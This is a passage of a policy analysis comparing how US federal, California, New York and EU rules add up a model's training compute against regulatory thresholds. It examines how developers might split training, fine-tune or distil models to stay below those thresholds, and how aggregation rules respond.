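In this example, there are 110 more firms than expected below 50 employees and 110 fewer from 50 to 52, which suggests that about 110 firms stayed small because of the law. With real figures, the estimate changes with the shape of the curve and with how many sizes the researcher leaves out when fitting it. People also like to report round numbers, which can create bumps unrelated to any law. Comparing the data with years before the threshold existed helps to rule this out. The method also needs many cases, and there are far fewer AI models near a compute threshold than French firms near 50 employees.

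Firms can produce the same bulge in different ways. A firm might have turned down business to avoid hiring a fiftieth person, or it might have 53 employees and report 49. Turning down business reduces jobs and output, while false reporting leaves production unchanged but deprives staff of rights they should have. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by comparing records that firms cannot easily falsify together. The French economists Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier found in 2010 that the break at 50 was much weaker in payroll records than in tax returns. Some of the bunching may therefore reflect inaccurate reporting rather than actual firm size, although the two sources also count employees differently.

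### Adding up, intent and substance

The simplest way these laws counter splitting is to add the parts together. A bank's software can total a day's deposits, and the customer can work out the result in advance. But the lawmaker has to specify what to add and over what period, and people can then divide the quantity in a way the rule doesn't cover.

A ban on acting with intent to avoid the threshold doesn't have to list every possible method. It works best when the motive is easy to prove. Ratzlaf had heard about the reporting rule from the casino and then went from bank to bank for the same purpose. A company that divides its work can usually also offer a commercial reason, and a prosecutor would have to show that avoidance was the purpose.

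Courts can also judge an arrangement by its substance rather than its form, as the EU Court did with the Vendée's electricity networks. Similarly, when an owner divides a workforce between companies, French courts can treat the companies as one "economic and social unit" and count all their employees together if they have common management, related activities and staff who form a single working community. This approach requires no proof of motive and can cover arrangements that no lawmaker foresaw, but the parties may have to wait years for a judge to decide whether they had one project or several.

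None of the three applies to a French firm that actually stops hiring at 49 employees, because it hasn't split anything and its full size is below the threshold.

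## The 10^26 threshold in the United States, from the 2023 order to state law

The US Treasury had a threshold for cash reports for 15 years before it told banks to add related transactions together. American rules on training compute changed in a similar way within about two years. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations but didn't specify which operations to add up. California kept that threshold in a September 2025 law and added an aggregation rule, which New York has since copied.

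### The 2023 executive order

The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Commerce was supposed to decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until it did, the three thresholds in section 4.2 of the order applied (Federal Register, 2023).

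| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold for biological models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences, was a thousand times lower than the general one. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations therefore had to be reported if its data were primarily biological sequences, but not if they were primarily text. Section 4.2 gave no percentage for "primarily", so it was unclear which threshold applied to a model trained on a mixture.

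The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second applied to hardware, so a company had to disclose a very large cluster even if it kept every training run small. The threshold corresponded to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips was far below the threshold and would need almost six months for the same work. But the definition covered only machines in one data centre, so a company did not have to report two linked sites that each stayed below the threshold.

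For models, the order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The order did not mention fine-tuning, which arguably belongs in the total because it is a kind of training. But "training" could also have meant only the large first run, especially as the EU was then drafting a law that would use the word "cumulative". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concluded that the order was unclear on this.

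### Commerce's proposal to count training runs

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules requiring regular reports to carry out the order. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), American companies and individuals would have to notify the bureau each quarter if they were conducting "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters.

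The proposal specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations. The 6 in the formula for training compute comes from the same convention. A developer who counted the pair as one operation would have halved its total.

The bureau also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, which made clear that fine-tuning counted. But the definition treated "training" and "training run" as the same thing, and no clause combined successive runs on one model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with another 7 × 10^25 months later. On a literal reading, these are two runs and neither is reportable, although the model has received 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The order itself referred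 to the compute used to train a model, which fitted the combined total better.

For clusters, however, the proposal dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so machines in several buildings would count as one cluster if the links between them were faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The bureau was still inviting comments on its thresholds and could have changed the wording in a final rule. President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal appeared.

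### California's vetoed bill

Meanwhile, California's legislature had passed S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gave two ways a model could become a "covered model". Each combined an amount of compute with a cost, which the developer would estimate from average cloud prices when training began.

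| How the developer made the model | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By training it | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million |
| By fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $10 million |

The cost test would have mattered more for initial training than for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before spending $100 million, and more as computation got cheaper. At the same price, the 3 × 10^25 operations in the fine-tuning test cost about $21 million, which was already above the cost threshold for fine-tuning, so the compute threshold would have determined whether a model was covered.

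The bill also required the developer of a covered model to take care that the model's "derivatives" did not cause serious harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with some fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. But the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or one of its derivatives, which left out further training of a model that was not yet covered.

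A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then later train it on new data with another 9 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's price, each stage would cost $63 million. A single run of the same total size would use 1.8 × 10^26 operations and cost $126 million, exceeding both thresholds. With two stages, the model is not covered after the first because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. The second stage uses three times the amount in the fine-tuning clause, but that clause applies only to models that are already covered.

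Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill this way and thought that fine-tuning a smaller model would not have counted. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the $100 million to include the developer's fine-tuning costs, which suggests adding the stages together. The text gives that reading some support, since the main clause covered a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, both stages are training in the ordinary sense, and courts were to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes. The narrow definition of fine-tuning supports Pistillo and Villalobos's reading. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide between the two readings.

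A draft from May 2024 relied less on a fixed number and also covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Splitting a training run would have helped developers less, because they would have had to consider how capable the resulting model was likely to be. The provision would also have made the threshold less certain, and the legislature removed it.

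The final bill did contain a rule against avoiding liability through company structure. If affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, a court would have had to disregard their legal separation and hold them jointly liable. Like the ban on structuring cash deposits, this rule depended on purpose. However, it determined only who would pay and did not add the companies' compute together.

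### Counting fine-tuning above 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a rule to fill the gap in Biden's order. They considered adding the EU's word "cumulative", but objected that it might cover every small adjustment to a model. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning typically used little compute, they wrote, and rarely gave a model new general abilities. They wanted regulators to count only fine-tuning extensive enough to amount to disguised retraining. They proposed a limit of 15 percent of the compute originally used to train the model, whether the developer used the extra compute all at once or in stages.

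The figure comes from a scaling law in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the random variation in a model's loss at about 1 percent, so they needed a fall of about 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that a model had really improved. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The increase in compute that brings loss down to 98 percent of its former level is then

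0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent more compute. They rounded this up to 15.

This is weak evidence for a legal limit. The scaling law describes models trained from scratch on broad text, so the calculation doesn't measure what fine-tuning does. The answer also depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of −0.10 would give 22 percent instead of 14.4. Hoffmann and colleagues' law also has a floor below which more compute cannot push the loss, and the exponent applies only to the part above that floor. If the floor made up half of a model's loss, a 2 percent fall in the total would take about 31 percent more compute.

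Those objections suggest that 15 percent is too low to guarantee a measurable improvement in loss. Yet much less fine-tuning can make a large difference to what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, and their base models. Fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of the original training compute had a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a method that drastically improved performance using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the pre-training compute. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities in one field, such as biology, would miss such improvements if it looked only for a fall in general loss.

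Ordinary post-training can also exceed the proposed limit. Erben and colleagues estimate that R1's post-training did, but DeepSeek was teaching the model to reason, not disguising a second pre-training run. If ordinary development uses that much compute, regulators can't use a fixed percentage to distinguish the two purposes.

The proposal works better as a way of limiting avoidance. A developer could leave at most 15 percent of the original compute uncounted, so no model could go much above 1.15 × 10^26 operations without passing the threshold. The proposal would also affect few companies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fewer than ten developers had trained models with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. They suggested that the American threshold would cover models of that size under their rule, but this doesn't seem to follow, because such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations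 of fine-tuning to reach 10^26.

### California's S.B. 53

Governor Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a fixed threshold rather than a percentage, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, is designed for general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The law has no lower threshold for biological models, and a model built only for biology might not count as a foundation model.

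Under the aggregation rule in the law's next paragraph, the total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The developer in the S.B. 1047 example, who trained one model in two stages of 9 × 10^25 operations, would now have to add the stages together and would have a frontier model. The rule has no minimum percentage, and the count never restarts, whereas a bank's count of cash deposits restarts each business day.

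The rule is clearest when a developer works on one model in successive stages. It doesn't specify how to treat several models that a developer trains in parallel and then combines. If four models each received 5 × 10^25 operations, a court would have to decide whether the combined model's "original training run" was one of the four or all of them. The rule also has no explicit provision for the compute used to generate training data or to train another model that generated the data.

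S.B. 53 also places extra duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the report required of developers that meet only the compute threshold as "high-level". A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and send state officials summaries of risks from its own use of its models.

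Affiliates are companies that control one another or are under common control, directly or indirectly. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue counts as large if its parent company had $600 million, so moving AI work into a small subsidiary doesn't avoid the fuller duties. But a new company that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little doesn't count as large, even if it trains a model with 10^27 operations. The law adds affiliates together only for revenue, and doesn't tell a developer to include an affiliate's computing operations when it counts compute.

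The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. This is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model and far below the EU's maximum fines. The penalty alone gives a company little reason to divide its training and accept a worse model, though the company would also consider publicity and the cost of compliance.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on the finished model's capabilities might be harder to avoid by splitting, but developers couldn't be sure before training whether their model would meet it. The legislature would have to enact any change the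 department recommends.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and she signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

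The version that lawmakers first passed set two tests for a frontier model. A model met the first if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model also qualified if it was distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

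The amendment removed the dollar test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of a frontier model and its aggregation rule almost word for word. Removing the distillation clause narrowed the law, but removing the dollar test widened it, since a model can now count even if its training cost less than $100 million.

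The earlier example of packing shows how much the distillation clause could have mattered. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the large model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, and each of the four smaller models that learn from its outputs costs about $7 million. If the smaller models had similar capabilities to the large one, all five would have been frontier models under the original version. Under the amended law, only the large model is one, and none of its compute counts toward the smaller models.

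The amendment also changed which companies count as large. The original test covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for all their frontier models together. New York now uses California's revenue test, which includes affiliates. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, which should help the office see whether apparently separate companies have the same owners.

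New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". S.B. 1047 had the same wording, but S.B. 53's definitions do not include it. Since a frontier developer is a "person" who trains a frontier model, New York could treat companies that divide a training project by agreement as a single developer. New York's law doesn't specify what evidence would show that they were acting in concert.

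### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants national rules in place of separate state laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the president had recently issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI when Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White say New York's law is in tension with the administration's efforts to promote comprehensive federal legislation. The administration's National Policy Framework for AI also favours overriding state rules, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) calls the New York law a significant counterweight to the framework.

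An executive order or a policy framework can't override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order did not stop New York from completing its amendment or Illinois from adopting its own 10^26 threshold in July 2026. S.B. 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, so a preempting act of Congress could end both the California threshold and its aggregation rule.

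### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a general-purpose model and another 4 × 10^25 to post-train it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, slightly above the threshold, but neither stage passes it alone.

| Rule | What it adds together | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified for fine-tuning | Unclear: the count is 1.1 × 10^26 or 7 × 10^25 |
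| Commerce proposal (2024) | Operations within one training run | No, if each stage is a separate run |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Later fine-tuning only if the model was already covered, on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading | No |
| S.B. 53 | The original run and all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as S.B. 53 | Yes, once the law takes effect |

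Whether S.B. 1047 would have covered the model also depends on the price of compute. Even if a court had added the stages together, the model would have cost about $77 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which is below the $100 million threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a higher price, about $100 million for 10^26 operations, which would put the model above the threshold at $110 million. Their 15 percent rule would count the post-training, which uses 57 percent as much compute as the pre-training.

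The answer under the two state laws is less clear if different companies carry out the two stages. Suppose one company pre-trains a model using 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and an unrelated company downloads them and does the post-training using another 4 × 10^25. The finished model still appears to be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But the duties fall on a frontier developer, which must have used, or intend to use, enough compute on the model to meet the definition. Read literally, the laws would not make either company a frontier developer on the basis of this model, because each used fewer than 10^26 operations.

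A court could avoid this result by attributing the compute already used to train the model to the second company. But then someone who made a small change to a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have to file the same transparency report as the company that trained it. The requirement that a developer itself use that much compute protects people who make such changes, but it also leaves the gap.

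If the two companies had planned the division together, New York could treat them as one person acting in concert and count their work together. In California, the state could argue that a company which arranged both stages had "initiated the training" of a frontier model. It could also cite the law's instruction that courts interpret it liberally.

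## How the EU adds up a model's training compute

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and New York's, and its aggregation rule is broader. A developer must count the successive stages of training and also some computation that doesn't change the model itself, such as generating training data.

### Article 51 and the 2025 guidelines

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the official text, with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

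Article 51 does not define "cumulative", but a passage in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, gives some guidance. The total covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more specific rules. They do not bind companies, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, and it has said it will follow the guidelines in doing so. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

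The guidelines count compute differently for each threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. The count for the 10^25 threshold is cumulative and covers much more. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose however much compute its developer used, so the 10^25 presumption does not apply to it.

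### What the provider must count

The Commission considers a model to exist from the start of its large pre-training run. It treats all later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad view because the boundary between one model and the next is hard to draw.

A provider therefore can't restart the count by renaming an updated model. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and then trains it further with 2 × 10^24 operations each year. The total is 9 × 10^24 after the first update and 1.1 × 10^25 after the second, which takes the model over the threshold.

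A provider might challenge the Commission on this point, because the preamble refers only to work done before deployment. The Commission could answer that the provider also deploys each updated version, so the extra training came before a deployment too.

A new pre-training run normally starts a new model with a compute count of zero. A provider that starts from existing weights or merges the weights of several models must include the compute used to produce those weights. Experts disagree over whether the count for some combined models should be the sum of their components' compute or only the largest component's figure.

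As a general rule, the provider counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the provider throws away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100.

Discarded samples can make up most of this part of the count. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 2.5 trillion tokens, and the provider keeps a tenth of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data takes

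2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting only the tokens that the provider keeps would give 2 × 10^23.

The rule makes no exception for private data that a provider buys, so the provider would have to find out how much compute the seller used. That can be difficult. Erben and colleagues describe UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A provider that bought a private dataset made in the same way would have to guess part of its total.

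### What the provider can leave out

The guidelines also list computation that a provider need not count. The boundary is sometimes narrow, as this comparison shows.

| Left out | Counted |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is not |
| A failed experiment in generating data, if the provider discards the results | Rejected samples from a batch that supplied some training data |
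| Research that only teaches the staff better training methods | Training the final model with those methods |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | Further training to correct the faults that testers find |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | Training the main model with those scores |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Training the student model on the teacher's outputs |
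| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | Doing those calculations the first time |

Leaving out the teacher's training favours packing, because a large model's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller models that learn from it.

The exclusion for research reflects the difficulty of assigning its compute to any one model. If a laboratory tries 50 small training runs and learns which settings work best, all its later models benefit. But the exclusion applies only when the benefit comes through what people have learned. If the laboratory also uses the weights from one of the small runs in the final model, the compute for that run counts.

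The exclusion for public data is harder to justify in some cases. The Commission reasons that people may be unable to tell synthetic data from other public material, which is persuasive for text that a developer collects from the web. But a developer that generates a dataset, publishes it and then trains on it knows where the data came from. The exclusion, read literally, covers this developer too. The preamble, though, lists synthetic data generation without an exception for public data, so the EU Court could decide that the developer must count the compute used to generate the dataset. Publishing the dataset would also give it to competitors.

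### An example near the threshold

Suppose a provider spends 1.6 × 10^25 operations on a new model, including its research and tests.

| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Post-training | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations and training a reward model | 1 × 10^24 | No |

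The first three rows add up to 1.1 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the threshold, although none of the three does so alone. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total would be 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the provider would have used the same data and compute and the model would be just as capable.

### Estimates and the 30 percent margin

The provider must estimate the cumulative total before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed, or will pass, the threshold. The notification includes the total to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. Providers send it through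 the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Providers can estimate training compute from the model's design, from the machines used to train it, or in any other way. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so using less precise numbers doesn't lower the total.

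Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24. With a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. At the top of this range, the model is over the threshold even though the estimate is accurate enough for the Commission. The same can happen with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. A provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may also have used only 9.8 × 10^24, which is under the threshold.

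The legal threshold remains 10^25, not 1.3 × 10^25, despite the margin. Under Article 51 it applies to the computation actually used, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 may not report 8 × 10^24 just because that figure falls within the margin. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. Even so, the Commission would find it hard to prove that a low estimate was dishonest. A provider near the threshold may also be able to choose whichever of the two standard methods puts its model below it.

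A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue to apply while the Commission reviews the case. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. It will not accept safety measures as a reason, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. A developer whose weak model is slightly above the threshold can lawfully make this argument instead of dividing the training.

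### When another company continues the training

Different rules apply when an unrelated company trains the model further. The European Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier, and treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

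The Commission uses a ratio because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed threshold, a company could modify a small model without becoming a provider, but become one by making the same change to a large model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

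Some important modifications fall below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's total compute on post-training, which is 25 percent of the compute used before that stage. This work turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, yet an outside company doing the same work would not have reached a third. The Commission could still treat that company as a provider, since the ratio is only an indication of a significant change, but it would need other evidence.

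If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate the amount, the modifier uses a fallback value, which depends on whether the original model is one with systemic risk.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which it becomes a provider (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Its training compute | One third of that amount |
| Only that it is a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25 |
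| Only that it is another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22, a third of 10^23 |

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Who has to notify the Commission depends on how the two companies are related and on what the second one knows.

| Second company's position | Result under the guidelines |
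|---|---|
| It works on the first company's behalf | The first company counts all 1.15 × 10^25 and must notify |
| It is unrelated and knows the original figure | It used 28 percent of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider |
| It is unrelated and can neither know nor estimate the figure | It used 75 times the fallback value, so it becomes a provider |

In the second row, apparently nobody has to notify. The first company stops counting at 9 × 10^24 because it neither did the later work nor commissioned it, and the second company is not a provider. California's law has a similar gap when unrelated companies carry out successive stages. Erben and colleagues would add the two companies' compute together and require notification once the total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold.

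In the third row, the second company becomes a provider because it doesn't know the original figure, but without that figure it can't work out that the finished model exceeds 10^25. It would have to document its modification and might never realise that it also had duties for systemic risk.

If the second company knew the figure and added 3.1 × 10^24 instead, it would pass one third of the original model's compute and become the provider. It would then probably have to notify the Commission, because a provider that starts from existing weights counts the compute used to produce them, and the total would be 1.21 × 10^25. The rule is more explicit when the original model is already classified as posing systemic risk. A company that becomes the provider of a modified version must then notify the Commission, and the modified version keeps that classification.

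The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications by unrelated companies. If a model starts with 6 × 10^24 operations and two companies in turn each add 30 percent to what they receive, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^25 without either company passing the one-third threshold.

### Work for a provider and shared projects

The first two rows of that table differ only in whether the second company was acting for the first. The Commission will decide such questions case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. For example, a customer that fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service may never hold the weights, so the Commission could treat the developer as the one making the modification and add the customer's training compute to the developer's total.

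A company that has another company develop a model and places that model on the market is the model's provider. If it hired four contractors to do a quarter of the training each, their compute would still count toward one total, because all the work would be done on its behalf.

The training compute of a consortium's joint model includes every member's contribution. If five organisations each contribute 4 × 10^24 operations to one training run, the total is 2 × 10^25. The provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. A looser collaboration, in which each member publishes its work and the next builds on it, would be harder to classify.

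A model sold only outside the EU can still fall under the EU's rules. If the developer clearly forbids its use in the EU and another company puts it into a product there anyway, that company becomes the provider.

### The counting rules in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues were among a pool of experts who advised the Commission while it prepared the guidelines. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, they propose a narrower count based on three rules.

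The first is that a provider should count computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that creates training material specific to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the study includes such material. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A count that left out the games would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. The games would also have been much less useful for training a different program, because their positions reflected AlphaGo Zero's skill at the time.

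Most synthetic text can train any model, so under this rule it stays out of the count even if it is private. Erben and colleagues compare it to text that people write, which takes the developer no compute to produce. They add that an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model generated them. These are good practical reasons, but they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The Commission's rule is closer to the law but harder to check.

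A post-training dataset can contain both types of material. To refine Tülu 405B, the research institute AllenAI had several models answer a set of prompts and another model rate the answers. The study excludes the answers and ratings because other developers could reuse them. It includes the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu gave to each answer, which were useful only for training Tülu. Computing these probabilities and training on them took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The distinction made almost no difference to Tülu's total, but it could determine whether a model that learned mainly from its own attempts crosses a compute threshold.

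The second rule requires providers to estimate their compute from both the model's design and the machines, and to compare an average of the two estimates with the threshold. This would stop a provider from reporting only the lower estimate. But the study is inconsistent about which average to use. Its main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), while an annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so only the geometric mean puts the model above the 10^25 threshold.

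Under the third rule, providers don't have to track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total. A provider that has tracked 9 × 10^24 operations could leave almost 2.25 × 10^24 more untracked, enough to take the model over the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues think errors of this size are tolerable because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a model well above or below the threshold, but it doesn't help much with one that a developer has deliberately kept just under it. Under the study's rules, the regulator can still ask for a full account of any technique it considers risky.

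| Question | Study | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| What counts by default? | Computation that updates the model or makes material specific to it | All computation that contributes to its capabilities |
| Does reusable private synthetic data count? | No | Yes, including discarded samples |
| How should a provider estimate the total? | By two methods, then take an average | By any method accurate to within 30 percent |
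| Can it leave small items untracked? | Yes, up to 20 percent of the total | No general exemption |
| Where is the threshold? | 10^26 proposed | 10^25 |

The provider in the earlier example, which used 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data, would count only 9 × 10^24 operations under the study's rules, which is below the present threshold. If the threshold were 10^26, the provider could have used ten times as much compute and still been below it.

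Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which they think a regulator could examine properly. Their forecasts of the number of models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Such a wide range supports their proposal to review the threshold twice a year better than it supports any particular figure.

They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep pace with the industry, but the leading laboratories could influence it by choosing what to disclose, and smaller developers planning a run couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when the run ended. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the incentive to split training for developers whose models fall between the old and new thresholds, and create it for those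 just above the new one. It would also raise the fallback value for modifying a model with systemic risk to 3.3 × 10^25.

### Models below the threshold

Under Article 51, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities. If a developer split its training and still produced one of the world's most capable models, that model would meet this condition. The condition is hard to apply because the Commission has not yet specified which tests show high-impact capabilities. For now, under the guidelines, only passing a compute threshold triggers the duty to notify.

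The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. One criterion in the annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is the number of registered end-users, so the Commission can consider how widely people use a model as well as how it performs.

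The Commission could use designation to deal with a divided training project without settling how to add up the compute used for each part. If a developer combined several smaller models into a very capable one, the Commission would assess the combined model as it is. This resembles the EU Court's functional test in the Vendée case.

But designation is slower than a compute threshold, because the Commission must first discover the model and gather evidence about it. The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so they can't cover the model's training and may not cover its first months on the market. Six months after the decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

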